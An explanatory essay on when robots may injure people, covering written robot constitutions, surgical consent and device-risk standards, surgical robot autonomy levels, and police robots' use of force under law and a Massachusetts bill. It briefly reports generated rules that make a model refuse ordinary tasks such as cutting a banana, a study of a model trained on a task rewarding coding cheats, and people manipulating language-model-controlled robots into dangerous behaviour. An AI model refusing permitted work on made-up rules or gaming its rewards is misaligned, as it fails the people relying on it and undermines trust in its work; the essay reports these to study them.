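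The video demonstrations produced simpler mistakes. In one, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. In another, it rejected cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers regard this as a moral judgement on which people differ rather than an error. Their method also generated the rule "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which might suit some care homes but could prevent a rescue robot from entering a burning building.

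Less absurd rules can cause the same problem. One constitution of 128 rules, derived from science fiction, averaged 81.7% on the ASIMOV benchmark at about 17,000 characters, and Sermanet and colleagues present it as a medium-length constitution that does well in both modes. A robot following the published version would find rules on each side of all three cases:

- **The trapped worker.** The robot must not put "long-term gain over immediate safety", which describes surgery rather well. It must also prefer the least invasive approach and explore every option before a drastic one, which would make it look for a jack first.
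- **The man with the knife.** The robot must respect people's right to freedom from violence, a right that belongs to him as well as to the woman. It should try to calm the situation down, but it must not merely observe when someone's safety is at risk.
- **The casualty in the smoke.** The rule against merely observing tells the robot to go in. Another rule forbids decisions based on incomplete data, and the robot cannot know whether her neck is broken.

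Taken literally, these rules would stop the robot in each case. A sensible model would probably read them as a person would and conclude that waiting for a spinal scan in a burning building is foolish. But the rescue would then depend on the model's judgment, and the constitution would serve mainly as a list of things to consider.

Another of the published constitutions requires the robot to communicate clearly and obtain consent "before performing any actions". This gives the worker the right to refuse the robot's actions, which the definitions of harm left out. But it also gives the attacker that right, and it prevents the robot from moving an unconscious casualty, because she can't consent. Medical and police work need different rules on consent, which is a good reason not to write one constitution for every robot.

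### A few fixed rules and a lot of judgement

The AI company Anthropic has proposed much broader principles, and Sermanet and colleagues tested some of them. The broadest is "Do what is best for humanity." On the questions drawn from hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% with no constitution, 91.1% with that sentence as its constitution, and 94.7% with six generated rules. A capable model apparently needs little instruction to recognise everyday dangers.

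Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, found something similar in a small language model with no robot body. He trained the model on a task that rewards cheating at coding, which tends to make such models behave worse in general, and had it check its own answers against an ethical question as it learned. The question used one of four standards: a version of Asimov's Three Laws, the same Laws with the Zeroth Law added, what Jesus would do, or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The choice of standard made a negligible difference to how well the model behaved afterwards. The evaluation used 24 harmless questions, so it does not show that the standards would agree about when harm is justified. They would disagree about breaking a man's wrist, which the First Law forbids but a reasonable, law-abiding person might do.

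Broad principles therefore seem to work well where most people already agree, but they are less helpful where an institution has to take a position. The researchers warn that maximising the benefit to humanity could hurt individuals unnecessarily, which is also the objection to taking Billy's organs. They want each workplace to edit its own constitution. A factory might order its robots to freeze whenever people are near, but a hospital could not use robots that did so.

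The fenced-area example suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A hospital could give its robot a few absolute rules that the robot can check without making a moral judgement, such as never cutting a patient whose identity it has not confirmed, and leave the model to judge whether the operation is worth the risk. The rules would prevent some serious mistakes even when the model judged badly.

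People have manipulated robots controlled by language models into dangerous behaviour, so Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before the robot carried it out. It would work like Arkin's ethical governor, but with a written constitution instead of coded constraints. They have tested the checking step but not the complete system.

Like the governor, this checker would depend on accurate inputs. Sermanet and colleagues stress that a constitution gives no protection without them. If a hospital's records listed the wrong leg for amputation, the checker could conclude that the patient had consented and the surgeon had approved, and let the robot cut off the healthy leg.

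## How do medical robots get permission to cut?

Hospitals already use machines that wound people, and none of these machines runs on a rule against harm. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the machine to the eye, and the lasers then follow a programmed sequence to cut a flap and reshape the cornea. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on automation in operating theatres, describes the same pattern in orthopaedics, where robots mill bone to make room for an implant. It also describes radiosurgery, which uses a planned dose of radiation to destroy a target inside the skull.

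A robot that obeyed the First Law's action clause would refuse all three jobs. Medicine allows them if the patient consents or an emergency makes consent impossible, somebody judges that the expected benefit outweighs the risk, and a clinician takes responsibility. A surgeon may not operate on somebody who has refused, even if the operation would help, and need not perform a pointless operation just because the patient consents to it.

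### Consent, and what replaces it in an emergency

In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He added that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in emergencies when the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Many other courts have since taken a similar position, though the details vary.

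An incision is still an injury when the patient consents to it, but consent makes the injury lawful, which is why medicine doesn't need a special definition of harm. Consent is also not an order that a robot would have to obey under Asimov's Second Law. It only removes one objection to cutting, and the surgeon may still decline.

A patient's earlier refusal can override the emergency exception. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario appeal court upheld damages against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident. The woman, a Jehovah's Witness, carried a card refusing transfusions. The doctor had probably saved her life, so on the counterfactual account he had not harmed her, but he had still wronged her. A robot could make the same mistake if it treated unconsciousness alone as permission.

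The English case *Re C* (1993) closely resembles the trapped worker's. A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia had gangrene in his foot, and his surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation. He refused the operation because he would rather die with two feet than live with one. The court found that he understood the choice despite his delusions. It barred the hospital from amputating without his consent, and he survived.

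The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now sets the test in England and Wales. An adult can decide for himself unless a problem with his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The test concerns how he decides, so he does not fail it by choosing foolishly. A language model might be quite good at asking a man to explain in his own words what will happen if he keeps his leg. Judging whether pain has overwhelmed him is harder, and at present a clinician has to do it.

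### How much risk may a device carry?

A patient can consent sensibly only if somebody has worked out what might go wrong. Manufacturers of medical devices do this under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment (ISO, 2019). An incision is an injury in the ordinary sense. The definition makes no exception for injuries that benefit the patient, and it is at least as broad as the wording that causes Asimov's robots so much trouble.

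The standard avoids that trouble because it limits risk instead of forbidding harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose the cutter on a bone-milling robot might slip and damage a ligament. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how serious that is, then reduces the risk, perhaps by restricting where the cutter can go. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still above the manufacturer's limit and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. The manufacturer must also check whether the safeguard has created new risks, such as the cutter stopping halfway through a bone.

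ISO requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk rather than setting a limit itself, so they still have to choose a number, as with λ in the amputation example. It also does not cover the decision to use a device on a particular patient. It notes that some of those decisions need a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's state of health, or the patient's own opinion. Medicine therefore requires two judgements, one about the device and another about each patient. A robot with a harm-avoidance rule would have to make both itself, possibly during an emergency.

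Counting only harms can also lead engineers to choose a useless robot. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, compared 31 designs for software that would remove a rabbit's appendix through small ports in the abdomen. They ran each design 16 times in a simulator and counted a violation whenever an instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its port. One existing medical-robotics model had violations in only 12% of runs, but it never closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue, and the researchers point out that a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing.

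The team therefore chose the design that most often reached the appendix and gripped it without a violation. It succeeded in 81% of runs and had violations in the other 19%. The design with the fewest violations had them in 6% of runs but succeeded in only 44%. The team had to weigh benefit against risk, and it seems to have chosen well, since the design had no violations when the team later ran it on a real robot with a rabbit cadaver.

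### Who is doing the operating?

Surgical robots have a further standard, IEC 80601-2-77, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2019) requires manufacturers to ensure that there is no unacceptable risk if, during an operation, the surgeon loses essential information, such as a clear picture, or the robot's control of its instruments deteriorates. An amendment, IEC (2023), followed, and a revised edition, IEC (2026), is in draft.

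The committee that wrote the standard disagreed about the word "robot". Regulators objected that the word implied the machine was performing the operation. The committee settled on "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and agreed that it "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some control or supervision.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and graded their autonomy on a five-level scale.

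| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hand movements |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a programmed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery |
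| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with little human intervention | 0 | |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | |

*Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 on a similar scale. It seems to give more weight to who does the cutting, whereas Lee and colleagues look at how much of the planning the robot does. A technical report described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* is more helpful here because it separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. TSolution One generates and executes the plan, but the surgeon selects it. Lee and colleagues found that all the robots at levels 2 and 3 control risk in this way, by having the surgeon decide which automated actions to allow.

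Giving the surgeon this role also settles who is responsible, at least on paper, but this arrangement may not work for more autonomous robots. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. Approval as a safe device might then not be enough, and a robot might need something closer to a doctor's licence. The evidence would also have to improve, because the submissions for only 19 of the 49 robots included clinical testing data.

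### Robots that cut without a surgeon's hands

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to do part of a gallbladder removal. They tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen in training. It succeeded every time without a surgeon intervening.

The robot uses two AI models. One monitors the operation and generates instructions in plain English, and the other turns each instruction into movements of the instruments. The first model also determines whether the next instruction continues the task or corrects a mistake. One example of a correction is "move the left gripper closer to me". The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some of them, a person deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed the robot how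 to recover.

Recovering from mistakes matters because the procedure has 17 steps, and a robot that got each step right 99% of the time but couldn't recover would fail in about one operation in six. In the videos, the robot misses the gallbladder with its gripper and reaches to clip two tubes at once instead of one, then corrects itself. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

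That title overstates the result. The robot performed only the clipping and cutting, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, from DeepLearning.AI, notes that it paused for people to load clips and change tools. The Robot Report says it was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. The robot worked on organs on a bench, with no patient who could bleed to death, so the experiment is much better evidence of dexterity than of safety.

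Live animals are a harder test. The same laboratory's earlier robot, STAR, operated on a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Yee and colleagues' robot learned from 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits. The team then used it on four other rabbits, with a tool that cuts tissue with an electric current. The robot removed the appendix in three of them, each time going from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. The longest of these runs took 34 seconds. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

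The surgeon still placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any moment. The robot's own software for recognising the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Five checks also had to pass before the cutting current could flow, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and a switch that the operator controlled. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, so a safety program halted it before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand.

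Neither experiment involved a human patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI.

A robot that looks like a surgeon may have very little autonomy. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reports that in 2026 surgeons at the University of California, San Diego, used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals. The surgeons controlled every movement remotely, which puts the robots at level 1.

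In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised a robot to make a much smaller wound. Aletta is the first standalone robot that can draw blood without an operator's hands on it. A trained phlebotomist starts each session and can supervise three machines at once. After the patient or the supervisor presses a button, Aletta finds a vein with infrared light and ultrasound, tightens a tourniquet, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on a bandage. It does not attempt the draw if it finds no suitable vein.

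Aletta meets all three conditions. The patient puts an arm in the machine, the phlebotomist is responsible, and the FDA weighed the benefit and risk under a procedure for new devices of low to moderate risk. The agency found that when Aletta attempts a draw, it succeeds at least about as often as trained phlebotomists do. That comparison leaves out the patients the machine rejects, who may well be the difficult ones. This hardly matters in an outpatient clinic, where the phlebotomist can take over, but a robot working alone at a factory could not pass its difficult cases to anyone.

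### Could a robot amputate the worker's leg today?

Emergency teams sometimes amputate limbs at the scene. *Nordic physician-staffed prehospital services* describes the usual procedure. The team anaesthetises the patient, tightens a tourniquet above the injury, cuts as far down the limb as possible and clamps the large blood vessels. There are case reports of success but no comprehensive studies, so a doctor judging the benefit and risk of an amputation has much less evidence than the manufacturer of a blood-drawing robot has.

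After the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, a Swiss rescue team amputated the arm of a 16-year-old boy who had been trapped under rubble for 55 hours. The team followed international search-and-rescue guidelines. It considered alternatives throughout, obtained his father's consent, sedated the boy for the operation, and arranged psychological support and aftercare. *A T2 Translational Science Modified Delphi Study* found that experts agreed such amputations should involve all of these steps. The experts also wanted teams to show photographs of the trapped limb when discussing whether to save or remove it.

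The factory worker is an adult, so the decision is his if he is able to make it. A doctor would explain the operation and tell him that the press will not move in time and that he will probably die if he keeps the leg. If he agrees, the doctor can amputate. If he understands all this and refuses, the doctor must treat his pain and keep trying to free him some other way. If he is unconscious and nobody knows of a refusal, the emergency exception lets the doctor go ahead without a relative's signature, though a relative might know what he would have wanted.

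*Prehospital damage-control amputation and packed red blood cell transfusion*, a case report from October 2026, shows how much depends on a qualified person reaching the patient. A machine with double rollers trapped a 30-year-old man by both legs in a remote mountainous area. A local team reached him in 41 minutes and applied tourniquets, but could not free him. The trauma team took another 2 hours and 42 minutes to arrive. It judged that neither leg could be saved, freed him, and then amputated both in 20 minutes. He lost about 300 ml of blood and was conscious before and after the amputation.

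A surgical robot with the local team might have saved him hours. Existing robots can approximate most of the physical steps, but in much easier conditions.

| Step | Closest existing ability | What if the robot stopped here? |
|---|---|---|
| Sedate the worker | Aletta can put a needle into a vein, but only to draw blood | He might stop breathing with nobody watching |
| Tighten a tourniquet | Aletta tightens one for blood draws, which does not have to stop an artery | He bleeds less, so there is time to fetch help |
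| Cut through skin, muscle and vessels | The rabbit robot cut off an appendix | He has an open wound and is still trapped |
| Saw through the bone | TSolution One mills bone to a plan based on a scan | The leg is beyond saving and still holds him |
| Clamp the vessels | SRT-H put clips on tubes in pig organs | He bleeds heavily if the tourniquet slips |

No robot has combined these steps, and none has performed them on a man lying under a press in poor light, without a scan of his leg. Teleoperation, in which a distant surgeon controls the robot, would be more realistic with today's technology. The surgeon could speak to the worker, judge whether he was able to decide, and take responsibility, so all three conditions could be met. But the surgeon could face the difficulties seen with the San Diego robots, which needed recalibrating in the middle of operations, took longer than usual and responded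 to the surgeon's hands with a delay.

If the robot had no connection to a surgeon, the third condition would fail even if the robot had the skill and the worker begged it to operate. A hospital could prepare for this by having a surgeon approve a narrow protocol for conscious patients who consent and would otherwise die before help arrives. That seems defensible, but the surgeon would take responsibility for a patient he or she had never seen.

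### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Engineers usually give a machine a safe state that it falls back to when something goes wrong. For a factory robot this is normally standing still, which suits the First Law's action clause because a motionless robot injures nobody. Aletta has a similar safe state. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the blood draw stops, leaving the patient with little worse than a small puncture.

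A robot that stops halfway through an amputation can kill the patient. An artery that it has cut through completely tends to shrink back and narrow, which slows the bleeding, but one that it has only partly cut stays open. If the robot froze at that moment because it had detected an injury, it would make the injury worse. Before the first incision, the robot could do nothing without causing harm itself, but once it has made a wound, somebody has to close it.

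Whether the robot should stop depends on how likely the fault is and how much harm stopping would do. Suppose carrying on with a real fault would do the patient 0.5 units of harm on the earlier scale, where death is 1. If stopping before the first cut does 0.001 units of harm, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a real fault is above 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2%. If stopping halfway through an artery does 0.2 units, the threshold rises to 40%. The robot could therefore be right to stop at a warning before the first cut but to carry on after the same warning a minute later.

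The IEC standard for surgical robots makes some allowance for this by distinguishing an emergency stop from a "protective stop", which halts the robot's movement but keeps the system able to resume. Either a person or the software can trigger a protective stop, and the manufacturer can have it switch off the cutting energy too. This design is sensible when a surgeon is there to clamp the artery while the robot is still, but it protects a patient who is alone with the machine much less.

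Surgeons reduce the problem by ordering the steps so that there are safe places to pause. In a gallbladder removal they clip a tube before cutting it, and in an amputation they tighten the tourniquet before picking up the knife. A robot could follow the same order and check for faults at each pause. Between pauses it would keep going unless that were clearly worse than stopping. It would also need a simple emergency routine, such as pressing on the wound, for faults that left it unable to continue the surgery.

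### Treating somebody who says no

Most people agree to treatment that will help them, so benefit and consent usually go together, but not always. A man with dementia, for instance, may keep pulling out the drip that is treating his infection. The drip does him good by any of the counterfactual definitions, but he is plainly trying to get rid of it.

The Mental Capacity Act lets staff restrain a patient who cannot decide about treatment himself if it is in his best interests. They must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and it must be in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is. A nurse might hold his hand away from the drip for a minute, but tying him to the bed all night would be much harder to justify.

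The treatment that would keep a patient alive longest is not always the right one, even when he cannot decide for himself. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness refused to let doctors amputate his infected foot, and without the operation he would soon die. The judge found that he lacked the capacity to decide. A robot that compared survival odds would have amputated, but the judge, after visiting him in hospital, ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests, largely because of how strongly he opposed it and what it would do to the rest of his life.

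Doctors may also medicate some patients partly to protect other people. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed a prison to give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill prisoner against his will if he was dangerous to himself or others and the treatment was in his medical interest. The prison's policy also gave him a hearing before a panel whose members were not currently treating him. This is closer to the knife attack than anything else in medicine. But the prisoner's danger to others was not enough to justify the drugs without a medical benefit to him, and the man at the station gets no medical benefit from a broken wrist.

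A robot that restrained patients would have to work in almost the opposite way to Aletta. Aletta's response to movement protects patients' veins and also lets them withdraw consent and end a blood draw by pulling their arm away. A restraining robot would have to keep hold of a patient who was struggling.

Such a robot would also never get tired, which is a reason to limit how long it may hold anyone. American hospitals in the federal Medicare programme may restrain a violent patient only to protect someone's immediate safety, and they must stop as soon as they safely can. A doctor, a suitably trained nurse or another qualified clinician must examine the patient in person within an hour. A hospital could program the time limit into the robot, but it would still need a clinician on the ward to examine the patient.

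## May police robots use force?

Police officers mostly use force on one person for the sake of another, whereas a nurse who holds a confused patient's hand away from a drip does it for the patient's own good. The legal conditions for police using force depend on who is threatening whom, a distinction the First Law doesn't make. But lawmakers and judges wrote those conditions for human officers, who can read a stranger's behaviour and whose own lives may be at risk.

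### The tests for human officers

A United Nations congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms in 1990. They are not a treaty, but they state the two usual tests for police use of force. Necessity means officers may use force only if non-violent means have failed or have no prospect of working. Proportionality means the force must fit the seriousness of the offence and the aim. Officers may fire at people only to deal with grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally give a warning first, and they must get medical help for anyone they injure.

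American courts judge whether an officer's use of force was reasonable. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer shot a 15-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to escape, even though he was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect unless it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

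*Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned a diabetic man who hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and the man's foot was broken during the stop. The US Supreme Court told judges to assess an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. They should consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges must consider what led up to the force as well as the moment of danger.

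Under *Graham*, an officer's motives do not matter if the force was reasonable. A court would find this standard easier to apply to robots than the doctrine of double effect, which requires working out what the machine intended.

Both sets of tests mainly define when officers may use force and seldom require them to use it. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a woman had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order against her estranged husband, who killed their three daughters. European human rights law can require police to take reasonable steps when they know of a real and immediate risk to somebody's life, but even this duty is much weaker than the First Law's inaction clause.

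### What a robot at the station would have to judge

To meet these tests, the police robot facing the man with the knife would need answers to several questions of fact.

| Legal question | What the robot would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Is there a threat? | Whether the object is a knife, and whether he means to use it on her |
| Is it imminent? | How soon he could reach her |
| Would something milder work? | Whether he would obey a warning, and whether the robot could block him or she could get away |
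| Is the force proportionate? | How badly a grip or a throw would injure this particular man |
| Is the threat over? | Whether he has dropped the knife or is trying to surrender |

A robot could probably judge distance and speed better than an officer can. Most of the other judgments about using force depend on what the person is thinking, and a mistake about any of them could make the force unlawful. A cook running for a train with his knives might look much like an attacker, just as a man with low blood sugar looked like a thief to an officer.

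The rarity of attacks makes this worse. Suppose 50,000 people a day pass through the station, one knife attack happens there each year, and the robot mistakes only 1 passenger in 100,000 for an attacker. It would still raise about 180 false alarms for every real attack. Human officers face the same problem, but usually somebody has called them, which makes a real attack far more likely, and they can look again before acting. A robot could also respond to calls and look again, provided its designers did not let it act on the first alarm.

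The robot would also need to know how sure it must be that someone is about to attack before it uses force. On the earlier figures, a broken wrist is a loss of 0.1 to the man, and being stabbed to death is a loss of 1 to the woman. A robot that added up everyone's losses would break the wrist of anybody it thought more than 10% likely to be about to kill, so it could injure almost nine harmless people for each attacker it stopped. Few juries would call that reasonable, although the Supreme Court has declined to turn probable cause into a percentage.

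*Graham* also makes allowance for officers who have to decide in a split second. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a robot that can measure a man's speed precisely but may not notice that he is joking. Someone would have to set a standard for what a robot should reasonably have understood.

### A machine has no life to defend

Officers who shoot somebody often say they feared for their own lives, and the law accepts this if the fear was reasonable. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in his 2016 article "Hands Up, Don't Shoot!" that a robot has no right of self-defence, so it could use lethal force only to protect other people. If the man at the station turns away from the woman and stabs the robot, he is damaging property, and American law does not normally allow deadly force to prevent that.

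Force is necessary only when milder means will not work, and a robot can safely try more of them than a human officer can. This would rule out much of the force that police now use. Suppose a driver at a traffic stop reaches suddenly into his jacket. An officer who waits to see what he brings out may be killed if it is a gun, so courts sometimes excuse an officer who shoots a man holding a phone. A robot can wait because it has no life to lose. It can also walk up to a man with a knife and keep talking to him even if he cuts it. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has made a similar argument for military robots, which need not shoot first when they are unsure of a target.

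But waiting does little harm only if nobody else is in danger. A robot that lets the man wreck it can no longer protect the woman, so it may have to defend itself for her sake. Officers also use force to make arrests, and under *Graham* resistance to arrest weighs in favour of using it. A robot could therefore have some justification for keeping hold of a shoplifter who pulled away, but hardly any for breaking his wrist.

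The argument applies equally to a remotely controlled robot. An officer steering it from a van is in no danger from the knife, and so cannot plead self-defence either, unless the man could reach the van.

### Heyns and Asaro on letting the machine decide

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, thought fully autonomous weapons should have no role in police work. In a 2016 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*, he argued that the case against them is even stronger in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and because the law on police force requires more personal judgement. A soldier may attack someone for being an enemy fighter, but a police officer has to establish that the particular person must be stopped now.

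Heyns also argued that letting a machine kill on its own calculation violates the target's dignity, because it treats the target as an object and leaves them no human to appeal to. Asaro had argued in 2012 that a killing can be lawful only if a person has considered whether it is justified. He compared this with a trial, which a court cannot hand over to an automatic process, and concluded that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to a machine.

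The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has replied that victims of autonomous weapons need not lose any more dignity than victims of weapons that people control. That seems right about some police shootings. An officer who fires within half a second has hardly deliberated, and the suspect has had no chance to appeal to anyone. The dignity objection is also much weaker when a robot breaks someone's wrist than when it kills, and the woman on the platform could fairly say that her life matters more than who made the decision.

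Heyns's point about judgement is harder to answer, because better hardware does not remove it. A robot would have to understand well what strangers are about to do, and its makers would have to show this with evidence from conditions close to real attacks. Heyns did think that machines could help officers control force more precisely where a person keeps meaningful control, and that the law should then hold those officers to a higher standard.

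### Who has decided so far

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a survey, treats the use of force as one of police robots' four main functions. It describes robots that range from flying drones to machines that swim, some of which can do more without a person than others. But in the best-known case of a police robot killing someone, people made every decision.

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill a sniper who had killed five police officers and injured nine other people (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). He was cornered in a college building, and negotiators had failed to persuade him to come out. The police chief, David Brown, approved a plan to fix explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, and officers drove it close to the man and set off the charge. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, later called this the first and only time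 a robot had been used for deadly force in the United States.

Brown said that the alternatives would have exposed his officers to grave danger. His argument relied on the risk to officers who would otherwise have had to storm the building, not on a right of self-defence for the robot. Whether the killing was necessary depends on whether the police could have kept the gunman cornered and waited, or used gas. The gunman had already killed five people and was still armed, so Brown's decision was at least defensible, but a robot programmed to prefer milder means might have gone on waiting.

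San Francisco nearly adopted a policy allowing such killings. In November 2022 its supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available, Har and Lauer report. Only a few senior officers could have authorised their use. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later, before police had used the power. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties in technology, the reversal made San Francisco the first city to ban police from using robots for deadly force.

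Axon, the company that makes Tasers, tried to develop a less lethal police robot. Its ethics board had voted 8–4 against a small trial of police drones carrying Tasers. In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had proposed rules for such drones, including one that people would decide when to use force and be responsible for it. This rule did not satisfy the members who resigned, because they objected to the weapon and to how Axon had pursued it, regardless of who controlled the drones.

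Later that year, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other robot makers signed an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The promise binds only the companies that signed, and Ghost Robotics, which did not, has built a robot dog with a rifle for military customers. In 2026 Adam Bry, head of the police drone supplier Skydio, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF concluded that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethics than on any law.

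Most police robots in use in 2026 watch, talk or carry things. In *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, Lipton (2026) reports that hundreds of American police departments have cleared a regulatory hurdle to sending drones ahead of officers. In *Humanoids in uniform*, the American police lieutenant Ravinder Singh writes that police in China use humanoid robots to patrol public places and help read number plates, while Dubai's police robots help tourists and take complaints. New York's police say that their robots, including a robot dog, are unarmed. When police use machines like these, the officers who arrive afterwards still decide whether to use force.

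The company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, using drones that can distract a gunman, crash into him or spray him with irritants. Its staff fly the drones remotely, so the person deciding to hurt someone may be a company pilot far from the school.

### A harm rule written by legislators

The ACLU of Massachusetts (2024) wants robots in the state to be used "to help people, and never to hurt them", which is close to the action clause of the First Law. Massachusetts legislators have tried to turn this idea into criminal law, most recently in *Bill H.5444*, widely known as the Responsible Robotics Act. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Boston Dynamics was among the organisations that testified for a related Senate bill.

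The bill contains two bans. The first prohibits anyone from making, selling, owning or operating a robot fitted with a weapon, defined as any device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person. A first offence carries at least 18 months in custody. The second prohibits anyone from knowingly using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass somebody or physically restrain them. It applies "whether or not acting under color of law", so it covers police officers on duty.

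The law exempts the armed forces, some defence contractors and holders of certain waivers. Police may use an armed robot, or one with a "disrupter" for disabling bombs, to deal with explosives. They may also use either kind to destroy property when somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

That last exception covers only the destruction of property, and nothing in the bill exempts police from the ban on restraint. The Athol Daily News (2026) nevertheless reported that police could still use armed robots against imminent threats, and the commentary on Mondaq gives a similar impression.

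| What a police robot does | Result under the bill |
|---|---|
| Blows up a suspected bomb | Allowed |
| Blasts open a locked door to reach someone who is about to be killed | Allowed |
| Fires a Taser or pepper spray at the man with the knife | Banned |
| Holds his wrist until officers arrive | Banned |
| Knocks the knife away with an ordinary mechanical arm | Not clearly covered |
| Kills a cornered gunman with explosives, as in Dallas | Banned |

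The gentlest way of stopping the man is therefore a crime. Hitting him might not be, since an arm designed for lifting boxes is not a weapon and a blow does not necessarily restrain him, though ordinary assault law would still apply to whoever was responsible. The legislators were presumably thinking of robot dogs pinning people down, which is a reasonable fear, but they seem to have overlooked hospitals. The bill has no exception for treatment or consent, so a nurse who used a mobile robot to keep a patient's hand away from a drip could be breaking the law.

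The property exception also makes intention matter again. Suppose officers blow down a wall to reach hostages, knowing that the blast may kill the gunman behind it. If they wanted only to open the wall, the exception seems to cover them, but if they wanted to kill him, it does not. The doctrine of double effect makes the same distinction, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the officers intended.

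The bill also leaves a gap for autonomous robots. Its definition of a robot includes machines that act on sensor data, but a person breaks the ban on restraint only by "knowingly" using a robot to restrain somebody. If a patrol robot grabbed a passer-by without an operator's command, it is not obvious that anybody would have committed the offence. A court might find that whoever programmed the robot to grab people had acted knowingly. That would be harder to find if nobody had programmed it to do so and a language model controlling the robot had selected grabbing as the best action.

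The third exception contains a drafting error. It lets police test robots and train for the uses that clauses (ii) and (iii) permit, but clause (iii) is the training exception itself, and clause (i), which covers bomb disposal, is missing. Under a literal reading, police could send an armed robot to destroy a bomb but could not rely on this exception to practise doing so. A judge would probably correct the error by considering what the legislators meant, which a robot that followed the text strictly might not do.

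The safeguards are also narrower than the news reports suggest. Police would need a warrant to send a robot carrying a weapon or a disrupter onto private property, or to track someone with it, wherever an officer would need one. This clause would not cover an ordinary camera drone. Every quarter, police forces would have to report each use of an armed robot, giving its target, its objective and the permitted reason. The state would publish the reports once a year, which would at least let the public see whether police were using the exceptions more often. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue.

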